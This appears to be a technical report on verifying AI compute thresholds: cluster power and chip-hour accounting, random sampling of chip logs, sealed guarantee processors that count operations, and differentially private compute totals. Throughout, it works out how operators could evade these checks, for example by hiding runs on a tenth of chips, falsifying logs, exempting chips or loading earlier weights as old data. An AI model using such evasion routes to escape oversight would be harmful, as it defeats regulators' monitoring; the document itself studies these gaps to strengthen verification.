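Even a perfect power reading could be consistent with more than one job. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while actually doing 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. To prevent this, the regulator would have to reject declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

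The pattern method compares each chip's readings with those expected from the declared job, and counts the chip-hours that match as accounted for. It does not need an estimate of utilisation, but an operator might be able to compress the declared job into fewer chip-hours without changing the pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest combining this method with the chip-hour method, because a programming change that raised utilisation above the regulator's assumption might also change the pattern.

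### The recomputation gap

Recomputation makes it hard to compare the compute an operator declares with the compute its chips perform, even when everyone is honest. In the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a run at 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The accounts need to include both figures, because otherwise a third of the chips' work is unexplained.

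Under the power method, the regulator has to decide how many operations to allow for each one declared. If it allows only one, the honest operator in this example appears to be hiding 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it allows 1.5, an operator that avoids recomputation can hide a third of its chips' operations. On the example cluster, the hidden operations would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 17 days.

Recomputation causes the same difficulty for the chip-hour method. If a third of the operations behind the example cluster's 40 per cent utilisation were recomputation, utilisation counted in declared operations alone would be about 27 per cent. If the regulator assumed 27 per cent, an operator that reached 40 per cent without recomputing could declare work that appeared to fill all its chip-hours but took only two-thirds of them, and use the other third for a hidden run.

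The regulator can narrow the gap by asking how much recomputation is plausible. The forward pass takes about two of the six operations in the usual approximation for training, so repeating all of it once adds a third. An increase of half would mean repeating parts of it more than once, so the regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation. But even an allowance of a third would let an operator hide a quarter of the cluster's work, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days.

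Baker and colleagues propose that operators agree to stay within a fixed ratio of performed to declared operations. The strictest ratio, one to one, would forbid recomputation and make training considerably less efficient. It would suit inference better, because running a finished model does not normally involve recomputation.

### A hidden run on a tenth of the cluster

Suppose an operator sets aside 5,000 of the example cluster's 50,000 chips for an undeclared run. These chips together perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The run leaves a 10 per cent gap in the accounts. The regulator can recognise this gap only if all other errors total less than 10 per cent.

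They could easily add up to more. The allowance for recomputation and the assumed utilisation both add uncertainty, and Yang and colleagues found an error of about 5 per cent in chips' built-in power sensors. A meter for the whole site avoids those sensors but includes the cooling and networking equipment, whose consumption the regulator must then estimate and subtract. Baker and colleagues point out that measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply.

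Some of these errors shrink as the accounts cover a longer period. Meta reported that throughput during the training of Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, and a monthly total would average this out. But a longer period does not reduce the error from a wrong assumption about utilisation.

How small a gap the regulator has to find depends on how long the operator is willing to wait.

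| Hidden share of the example cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 5% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 1.6 years | 16 years |

Within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for training, a hidden run needs 10.6 per cent of the example cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 1.1 per cent to reach 10^25. At a site with 200,000 chips, the shares needed are 2.6 and 0.3 per cent. Accounts accurate to within 5 per cent would therefore be enough to detect a hidden 10^26 FLOP run on the example cluster, but not at the larger site.

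Shorter reporting windows help expose hidden work if the operator concentrates it in a few days. A run that uses the whole example cluster for 5.8 days leaves a gap of 6.4 per cent in the quarterly accounts, but in daily accounts almost all the work is missing for nearly six days. A patient operator would instead hide the same share of work every day, leaving a constant 10 per cent gap that looked like a poor estimate of utilisation.

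Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors are suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern, probably in the early years of an agreement. They would also set the limits for each check below the level that matters, for instance at half. Otherwise an operator could do half of a prohibited run within the margin of error at a known site and the other half at a secret one.

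With stricter assumptions, the regulator would find more hidden runs but would also accuse more honest operators, some of whom have good reasons to run their chips inefficiently, such as giving users faster answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could help operators reach the efficiency it assumes, or at least base the assumption on what operators achieve in practice.

### Ruling chips out with slower networks

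An operator can avoid much of this arithmetic by showing that certain chips could not have joined a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

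Recomputation and utilisation hardly matter for these chips, because a group of 128 of the example cluster's chips would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP on its own, and about two and a half years even at peak speed. If the operator divided 49,000 of its chips into such groups, the regulator could concentrate on the remaining 1,000, which would need 289 days to reach the same total.

The limits might slow permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. They would also fail if developers learned to train across slow connections. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for this by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency.

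### Opening the logs of a few chips

Shavit's scheme relies on finding evidence of the hidden run in the snapshots of model weights that each chip saves, so it does not need a precise site total. The chip takes these snapshots at random moments so that the operator cannot swap in harmless weights just beforehand. It also computes a hash of each snapshot, which is a short code that changes if the data changes at all but does not reveal the data.

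Inspectors later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and read the stored hashes of model weights. For each hash, the operator must produce the record of a training run that would have led to those weights, and inspectors then test that record.

If a site has N chips, m of them took part in the hidden run and inspectors choose s at random, the chance of missing all m is approximately:

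(1 − m/N)^s

If a run uses a tenth of the chips in the example cluster, the chance that a random sample of 44 chips misses it is 0.9^44, or just under 1 per cent. Inspectors who check fewer than one chip in a thousand therefore have a 99 per cent chance of choosing at least one that took part. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips in the run, not the size of the site. A site ten times as large with a tenth of its chips in the run would also need a sample of 44, whereas a run on 1 per cent of the chips would need 459.

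This calculation assumes that every chip involved has a usable log. Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5 per cent of the chips would have no snapshot after 30 days of work. Allowing for this raises the required sample only from 44 chips to 47. Faulty or falsified logs are a more serious problem. If half the chips in the run had logs that showed no sign of it, inspectors would need to sample 90 chips for the same 99 per cent chance of detecting the run, and if all of them did, no sample would be large enough.

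Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but argues that most such attacks leave physical damage, which an inspector holding the chip could find. He also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, because there was no reliable way to tell neural network training from work such as climate modelling. If the operator of the example cluster could choose 5,000 chips to exempt, it could put the entire hidden run on them, and inspectors would never find it by sampling.

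The scheme also guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot taken before a model crosses the threshold does not show that the model later crossed it. On a tenth of the example cluster, a run would take 116 days to reach twice the threshold. The restriction matters less for undeclared runs, because a hash the operator cannot explain is suspicious however small the model is.

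Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, more than five times the stock in 2022, but that may be too few now. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost four million data centre chips in 2023 alone.

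### What each design exposes

Compute accounting is not necessarily the more private design, even though its result is a single remainder for the site, because inspectors have to check the declared work before they can subtract it. The declarations that Baker and colleagues describe include model weights, training code and users' data. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors test this material only inside a secure facility or on protected hardware that releases little more than the result of the test.

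In Shavit's scheme, inspectors take away hashes, but they also need to test the training record behind each hash. Sampling 44 chips reduces the number of records to test only if the site runs many different jobs. If one large model occupies the whole cluster, all 44 chips lead to the same record.

Both designs require the regulator to know how many chips the site has, a number Reiss and colleagues would rather keep secret. Shavit's design also requires serial numbers. He suggests moving the selected servers to a neutral site, with their storage removed, so that inspectors do not have to enter the data centre.

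### Combining totals with a sample

A regulator could ask for cluster totals and a hash of each chip's daily record, then inspect a few of the records. For the example cluster, this means 50,000 hashes a day, which take up 1.6 megabytes at 32 bytes each. The operator keeps the records but hands over the hashes before the regulator chooses its sample. If the operator then changed a sampled record, it would no longer match its hash.

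| | Cluster accounts | Random chip logs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator receives routinely | Site totals and declared jobs | List of chips | Site totals and a hash for each chip |
| Inspectors open | Parts of the declared work | Logs of about 44 chips and the training behind them | Records of about 44 chips, and more if the totals don't add up |
| A run on a tenth of the chips can escape if | Other errors reach 10% | The operator falsifies logs or keeps chips out of the sample | Both failures happen together |

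The opened records would also improve the totals if they include each chip's utilisation. Suppose average utilisation is 40 per cent and individual chips typically differ from it by five percentage points. With a sample of 44 chips, the regulator could estimate the average to within about 1.5 points, an error of less than 4 per cent. It could then detect a 10 per cent gap that it might have missed if it had assumed a utilisation figure.

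A mixed workload would need a larger sample. If half the chips train models at 40 per cent utilisation and half serve users at 10 per cent, the average is 25 per cent, and a sample of 44 chips would estimate it only to within 18 per cent of its value. Reducing the error to 5 per cent would require about 550 chips. Sampling the two groups separately would require far fewer, but the regulator would have to trust the labels that identify each group.

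An operator could try to keep a run out of the sample by using very few chips. If it used 250 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the example cluster, a single sample of 44 would miss them all about 80 per cent of the time. But those chips would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors drew a new sample every month, they would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips within a year.

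The totals are most useful for detecting work on chips that have no accurate log. If the operator ran the hidden job on exempt chips, the site would still use power that the opened records did not explain. This unexplained power would be weaker evidence than a suspicious hash, but it would give inspectors a reason to examine the exempt chips. The totals would help less if the same weakness let the operator falsify both the logs and the meters.

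Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a working data centre. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that every verification tool is imperfect and that regulators will often have to combine tools to make up for each one's weaknesses.

Sampling would also produce false alarms. If 1 per cent of honest logs contained an unexplained error, a sample of 44 would include at least one such log about 36 per cent of the time, so the regulator could not treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly serious responses, starting with a request for clarification and possibly ending with partial penalties or a demand to pause the cluster.

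### Rules that a total cannot check

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, objects to relying on totals at all. He considers an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, and expects that a model's total training FLOP, or a site's split between training and inference, would reveal little about whether either side was complying. He lists five rules that such states might want, and the right-hand column below applies his objection to each.

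| Possible rule | What a compute total could add |
|---|---|
| Keep a model's written reasoning readable by people | Nothing |
| Register every version of a model during and after training | Signs of unregistered training, if it was large |
| Use only approved models, even inside the company | Signs of unexplained use, but not which model |
| Forbid listed uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns | Nothing |
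| Hold regular summits on AI safety | Nothing, but none is needed |

The fourth rule shows the problem best. Suppose a government uses an approved model with 200 billion active parameters to write ten billion tokens of propaganda. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which the example cluster can perform in 200 seconds. No plausible accounts would reveal the propaganda, and they would look the same if the cluster had been used for those 200 seconds to answer homework questions.

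Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass on every chip. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between servers and give the other state only signed hashes of it. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the operator would open the matching records in an isolated room that releases only an agreed answer. He hopes the equipment will cost less than 10 per cent as much as the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He presents the design as a draft for others to criticise.

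His objection is convincing for rules about how people build and use models, but much weaker for the laws that use compute thresholds, because those laws limit the total itself. A regulator applying the EU's 10^25 presumption does not need to know what anyone asked the model to write. It can also impose fines and demand documents, which rival states cannot do to each other.

Regulators still need totals when they have detailed records, because even a perfect record of every job that passed through the monitored cables would miss a job that avoided them. Cankaya recognises this and lists resource accounting among his additional defences. Baker and colleagues likewise use compute accounting to search for undeclared work rather than to test whether declared work follows the rules.

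How much detail a regulator needs therefore depends on the rule. An agreement to stop very large training runs could rely mainly on accounts and a sample of chips, while a ban on particular uses would require access to the models' inputs and outputs. Harack and colleagues think that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing in general, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort.

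## Counting a model's operations on the chips and disclosing only the result

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator only needs to know whether each model exceeds it, but cluster accounts and chip samples both require inspectors to examine far more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes counting the operations in hardware instead. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed case with a simpler processor, called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would count the operations used to produce each result, sign the count and disclose only as much of it as the rules require.

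In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose placing the guarantee processor where all data enters and leaves the chip. They consider the network card the most promising location because another company could modify or replace it without redesigning the AI chip.

### Adding up receipts

When a chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a receipt, a signed record of the computation behind that result. The receiving chip's guarantee processor combines the receipt with its own record and attaches the combined record to whatever its chip sends next. When training ends, the record attached to the finished weights goes back to their random starting values.

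A single running total, the obvious method, counts some work twice. Suppose two chips train a model together. In each training step, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and chip B performs 1,000. They then exchange results so that both can apply the same weight update.

| Stage | With one running total | With a separate entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, before the exchange | A has 2,000; B has 1,000 | A's log: A 2,000. B's log: B 1,000 |
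| Step 1, after the exchange | Both have 3,000 | Both logs: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| Step 2, before the exchange | A has 5,000; B has 4,000 | A's log: A 4,000, B 1,000. B's log: A 2,000, B 2,000 |
| Step 2, after the exchange | Both have 9,000 | Both logs: A 4,000, B 2,000 |

The chips performed 6,000 FLOP, but the running total is 9,000 because each chip adds the other's total, which already includes the first step. The error roughly doubles with every step. After ten steps, the running total would be 3,069,000 instead of 30,000.

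Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. When a receipt arrives, the processor compares it with its own log and keeps the higher figure for each chip. A chip's counter only rises, so the higher figure includes the lower one. Adding up the entries at the end gives the correct total.

The log stays fairly small. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, so the example cluster's would be about 1.4 megabytes.

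A chip may also keep computing while it sends a result, after the receipt has left. The processor therefore adds an allowance to the receipt in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The allowance doesn't build up, because the other chips keep the highest figure instead of adding the figures up. An allowance of one second's work for every chip in the example cluster is 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of the EU threshold.

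### Why the count belongs to a model

Unlike a cluster total, receipts can show whether the example cluster's 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP a week went into one model or ten. If ten groups of 5,000 chips each train their own model and exchange no data between groups, each model's log lists only its own group's chips and adds up to 1.21 × 10^24 FLOP a week. If all the chips work on one model, its log lists them all. The log also continues across quarters and sites, as long as it is kept with the weights.

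The count covers all the work that could have influenced a result, even if it did not. If the cluster trained the ten models one after another without restarting, the last model's log would show all 1.21 × 10^25 operations, and that model would wrongly appear to exceed the EU threshold. To prevent this, the operator in Petrie and Aarne's design switches the chips off before a new job for long enough to erase their memory. Each chip then gets a new identifier and a counter set to zero.

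A developer can't use a restart to erase the record of earlier compute, because the restart also erases the weights. To continue training, the developer has to load a saved copy of the weights, which either comes with its log or enters the system as unexplained data.

Even a correct count for every model can miss a system made of several models. A developer could train ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and pass each user's question to whichever suits it best. Every model would be below the EU threshold, and the chips could not easily detect that the models belonged together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that regulators ask for basic information about training runs and look for many similar ones at the same time.

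### Data from outside the system

All training uses data from elsewhere, and a developer could hide an earlier model's weights in it. The guarantee processor would record the size and a hash of everything that comes in. Petrie and Aarne propose two further safeguards. An auditor could confirm that the data matching a hash is human-made, perhaps by checking random pieces of it, or the system could accept only data shown to have existed some months earlier.

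Requiring outside data to be at least three months old works better with a hard limit on compute than with a reporting threshold. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if chips stopped at 10^26 FLOP, a developer subject to this delay would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. But under a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, wait three months, load the weights as "old data" and add another 9 × 10^24. Neither log would exceed the threshold, although the model's total would be 1.8 × 10^25.

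An audit could catch this, but the weights would be a small part of the data to be searched. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training it up to the EU threshold would take 16.7 trillion tokens, or about 67 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The hidden weights would make up 0.3 per cent of the data, so an auditor would have to check about 1,500 random pieces for a 99 per cent chance of finding any of the weights. The auditor would also have to recognise them, which could be hard if the developer had disguised them as text.

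### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

Fine-tuning is easy to count on chips with guarantee processors because the log continues. The detailed log is also necessary if a developer later merges two versions of a model. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and two fine-tuned versions each took another 10^24. Adding the versions' totals gives 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. But both logs include the same original 6 × 10^24, which counts only once, so the merged model's total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold.

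If the developer releases the weights for use on ordinary chips, the log can't record later changes to the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says later fine-tuning and merging are unlikely to improve a model more than a tenfold increase in compute would. It recommends setting limits low enough to allow for this. That may be acceptable for a treaty limit, but under a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold allowance would extend the law's duties to models trained with 10^24 FLOP.

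Synthetic data can make the count far too high. Text generated on these chips carries a receipt that covers both its generation and the training of the model that generated it, because that model's weights have their own log. Suppose a small model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, partly on unpublished text that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. If the parent model, which generated the text, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the small model's log adds up to 5.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because a provider need not count the parent model's training. The entries for that training could be subtracted, but someone would first have to identify them.

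The count can also be too low because, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to write examples of reasoning. If 100 chips each write and grade their own examples and only ten send any on, the training log includes the work of only those ten, although the Commission's rule on discarded samples would include the work of all 100.

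### What a regulator would have to trust

The design depends on counting each chip's operations correctly, which Petrie and Aarne assume is possible. They suggest using the chip's built-in counters, reading the programs it runs, or estimating the count from its power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers built-in counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because they were designed to find faults and because firmware can access them. As a further check, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

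The regulator must also trust the sealed case and the secret key inside it, since anyone who extracted a key could sign false receipts. Cases that visibly show tampering are enough for checking past work, provided someone inspects them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best cases available today.

A company subject to domestic law is a less capable opponent. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees in cheating, for fear of whistleblowers. But the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which they cite as an example, involved dozens of people.

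Finally, the receipts cover only chips that have a guarantee processor. A developer could carry out an undeclared run on older chips, and the regulator would have to find it by other means.

### What exists by late 2026

Nobody appears to have built or tested the multi-chip count. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both on-chip metering and the guarantee processor's verified claims as plausible but lacking a working prototype.

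Some related systems are further along, though none seems to count FLOP:

- *PAL*M* (2026) describes a working prototype that certifies facts about a model, including how a developer fine-tuned it, on a single Nvidia H100.
- *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out a protocol in which a secure processor repeats randomly chosen training steps and then certifies the finished model. This resembles the random checks that Petrie and Aarne want.
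- *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents software that developers wrap around their training code and that sends proofs of each step to a verifier.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach. They estimated that an outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. They expected that if chip makers had to build the processor into new designs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier.

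The effect on speed is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to nearby chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, or about 0.5 per cent for its slower connection to the wider network. But these figures cover only encryption, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would slow the chip.

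### How much of the total to disclose

The detailed log would reveal how many chips took part and how much computation each one did, so it should stay encrypted along with the weights. The guarantee processors can reduce it to a total, or to a statement that the total is below some limit. The table shows what a regulator would receive for a model trained with 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming a perfect count.

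| Disclosure | Regulator receives | True totals for which the EU threshold stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 2.34 × 10^25, to the last operation | None |
| Two significant figures | 2.3 × 10^25 | 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 |
| One significant figure | 2 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Above or below 10^25 | Above | None |

Rounding leaves a range undecided here only because some totals below 10^25 round up to it. If the processors always rounded down, every total reported as 1 × 10^25 or more would have reached the threshold, and no range would be undecided, even with one significant figure.

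A yes-or-no answer is as useful as the exact total for applying the threshold, and it reveals much less about the model's size and training data. An error in the count can still make the answer wrong. With an error of up to 5 per cent, the answer is reliable except for true totals between about 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, or 5.5 to 6.1 days' work on the example cluster. With the EU's 30 per cent margin, that range widens to 4.5 to 8.3 days.

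If the system reports only "below", the regulator can't tell whether a model was close to the threshold, as it could from a number. The system could return a third answer, "too close to call", but that would reveal the total to within about 5 per cent.

A company that modifies the model may also need more than a yes-or-no answer, because the Commission's one-third rule depends on the original's total. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit for the modification is 2 × 10^25. A company told only that the original is "above" may have to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth of that limit. The chips could avoid this by comparing the two figures in the log and reporting only whether the modification used more than a third of the original's compute.

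### How repeated questions reveal the total

A regulator learns little from one yes-or-no answer, but can soon work out the total by choosing a new threshold for each question. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time. Suppose the model used 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator knows only that the total is between 10^24 and 10^26.

| Question | Is the total above … ? | Answer | Remaining range |
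|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.00 to 10.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.16 × 10^25 | No | 1.00 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.78 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.37 × 10^25 | No | 1.78 to 2.37 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.05 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.05 to 2.37 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 2.21 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.21 to 2.37 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 2.29 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.29 to 2.37 × 10^25 |

Seven questions divide the original range into 2^7 = 128 parts. The top of each part is 100^(1/128) = 1.037 times the bottom, so the regulator knows the total to within about 4 per cent, roughly as precise as the two significant figures in an EU notification. Three more questions would narrow the range to less than half a per cent.

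Much less information leaks if the regulator has to fix all seven thresholds before getting any answers. The thresholds then divide the range into only eight parts, and the upper end of each is 1.78 times the lower end.

Asking about the same threshold every day can also reveal roughly how fast a cluster is running. On the example cluster, the answer would change from "below" to "above" between five and six days after training began. Anyone who knew the start date could work out that the cluster performed between 1.7 and 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If the run lasted 30 days at that speed, its total was between 5 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

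Another company with access to the system could keep the threshold fixed and change the model instead. It could merge the weights with those of small models whose totals it already knew, and see which merger changed the answer to "above". If merging in a model with a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP left the answer at "below" and merging in one with 3 × 10^24 changed it, the original model's total must be between 7 and 8 × 10^24.

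### Rules on what a regulator may ask

O'Gara and colleagues call for limits on how outsiders may obtain and use information from this kind of hardware. Fixing the compute threshold and allowing only one answer per model would prevent all of these searches. The guarantee processors could enforce the one-answer rule by storing the first signed answer and returning it to every later request.

The rule has to define a model broadly, because if every saved copy counted as a new model, a regulator could ask about each day's copy and follow the run as closely as with daily questions. The Commission's definition, which includes all later development by the same provider, would work. Companies that modify or merge models could still get answers about their own versions, but these should go only to the regulator.

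An answer of "above" is final because a cumulative total never falls, but later training could make an answer of "below" out of date. The regulator could ask once when the model is released and then once a year until the answer changes. That would show the year in which the model crossed the threshold, but not how fast the developer's cluster was. Adding noise to the answers would let the regulator ask more often, but some answers would be wrong.

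Several laws with different thresholds would also reveal more about a model's compute than a single law would. Answers for both 10^25 and 10^26 operations place a model in one of three bands, which is probably harmless, but each additional threshold narrows the bands.

The threshold must also be hard to change. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processors accept an update only if enough of the approved parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Changing a compute threshold should require as many signatures as a full update, even if it looks like a minor setting, because anyone who could change it freely could carry out the seven-question search.

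## One noisy total: whether a differentially private report can settle a threshold

Sealed hardware that gave an exact yes-or-no answer would settle whether a model is over a compute threshold, but nobody appears to have built it. An operator could instead send an ordinary total with random noise added. The noise would have to be large enough to hide the details the operator wants to protect, but small enough for the regulator to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. Differential privacy is the standard way to calculate how much noise is needed to hide those details.

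No published proposal appears to apply differential privacy to AI compute totals. The closest is *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases*, which lists differential privacy among the techniques that could let outsiders use information about AI systems without misusing it. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a developer's compute use, while protecting its intellectual property and its users' data, as an open problem. The calculations below are therefore illustrative and use the example cluster.

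### What differential privacy promises

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a count of the 52-year-old women in a dataset. The count is 523 with one particular woman's record and 522 without it. An attacker who already knows about the other 522 can learn her age from the exact count. If the publisher adds random noise, either dataset could produce either number, and the attacker can only judge which dataset is more likely.

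Differential privacy limits how much more likely one can be than the other. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one protected unit. A noisy procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible reports:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy parameter, and smaller values give more protection. At an epsilon of 1, no report can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A rival who started with even odds on whether the operator ran a certain job could be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the report. At an epsilon of 5, the limit is 99.3 per cent.

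Differential privacy limits only what a rival learns from a unit's inclusion in the data. It does not stop a rival from estimating a site's computing power from the size of its electricity supply.

The usual way to protect a total is to add Laplace noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and becomes exponentially less likely as it gets larger. Its scale is:

b = sensitivity / ε

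Sensitivity is the most the total can change when one protected unit changes. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2026) gives the standard formula for the size of the noise, b. It follows that the error is at most about 3b in 95 per cent of reports.

### The unit of protection decides the error

Whoever designs a differentially private report has to choose what unit it protects. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, distinguish protecting a single record from protecting everything one person contributes, which may be spread over many records. Perrier, Asghar and Kaafar (2018), in *Private Continual Release of Real-Valued Data Streams*, point out that a commuter may not mind revealing a routine trip to work but may want to hide an occasional detour. Protecting single records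 is enough to hide the detour.

For a compute total, the unit could be an hour's work by one chip, a job, a day's work by the whole site or an entire training run. The noise has to allow for the largest change a unit could make, so the sensitivity depends on the chips' peak speed and not on their usual 40 per cent utilisation. With an epsilon of 1, the example cluster's figures are:

| Unit of protection | Sensitivity (FLOP) | 95 per cent error (FLOP) | Error as a share of 10^25 | Error as a share of 10^26 |
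|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for one hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 | One millionth | One ten-millionth |
| A day's job on 1,000 chips | 8.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| The whole cluster for a day | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 129% | 13% |
| A 30-day run on the whole cluster | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 39 times | 3.9 times |

Noise that hides one chip-hour has no practical effect on comparing the total with either threshold, but it protects almost nothing a competitor would want to know. It might conceal that a single chip failed. Noise that hides a day's job on 1,000 chips is more useful because it could conceal a small experiment or a short round of fine-tuning. Noise that hides a day of the whole cluster's work could conceal a one-day outage, but its error is larger than the EU threshold.

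Larger jobs get much less protection. If a job changes k units, the guarantee for the whole job has an epsilon k times the original, a rule that Li and colleagues call group privacy. Suppose the unit is a day's work on 1,000 chips, the original epsilon is 1, and the operator runs a job on 10,000 chips for a day. The job counts as ten units, so its epsilon is 10, and some reports could be 22,000 times as likely with the job as without it. The operator could not hide a large run by listing it as many small jobs, because the guarantee would only protect each piece separately.

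The same noise therefore has a different epsilon for every unit. With a scale of 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, epsilon is about 0.00004 for a chip-hour, 1 for a day's job on 1,000 chips, 50 for a day of the whole cluster and 1,500 for a 30-day run. An operator could truthfully quote any of these values for the same report, so an epsilon means little unless the operator also states the unit.

The definition of a unit also affects whether the report hides the number of chips. In one version of differential privacy that Kifer and colleagues describe, the two datasets being compared differ only in the content of one record, and the number of records is public. If the records are chip-hours over a known period, anyone could work out how many chips the site has.

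### Reducing the noise with a cap

Scaling the noise to the largest possible reading can add more noise than necessary. A day's commute can't exceed 24 hours, for example, but nearly all are far shorter. Perrier and colleagues therefore use a differentially private method to find a more realistic maximum from the data, and scale the noise to that. On average, this made the results 3.5 times as accurate for train journeys and nine times as accurate for supermarket spending.

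A cap helps less with compute totals, because chips already run fairly close to their maximum. A cap at 40 per cent of peak speed would make the noise 2.5 times smaller, but the report would leave out any work above the cap. An operator that ran its chips at 50 per cent would therefore under-report its compute by a fifth. For jobs on 1,000 chips, that error would be far larger than the noise the cap removed.

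### Comparison with the EU's 30 per cent margin

Noise is a problem only if it adds much to the uncertainty regulators already accept. The table shows which reported totals would leave it unclear whether the true total is above each threshold. It uses the 95 per cent error for noise and the EU's 30 per cent margin for estimates.

| Source of uncertainty | Undecided range for 10^25 | Undecided range for 10^26 |
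|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent margin alone | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 |
| Noise hiding a day's job on 1,000 chips | 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 | 9.97 × 10^25 to 1.003 × 10^26 |
| The same noise plus the margin | 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.45 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 |
| Noise hiding a day of the whole cluster | Anything up to 2.3 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.13 × 10^26 |
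| The same noise plus the margin | Anything up to 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26 |

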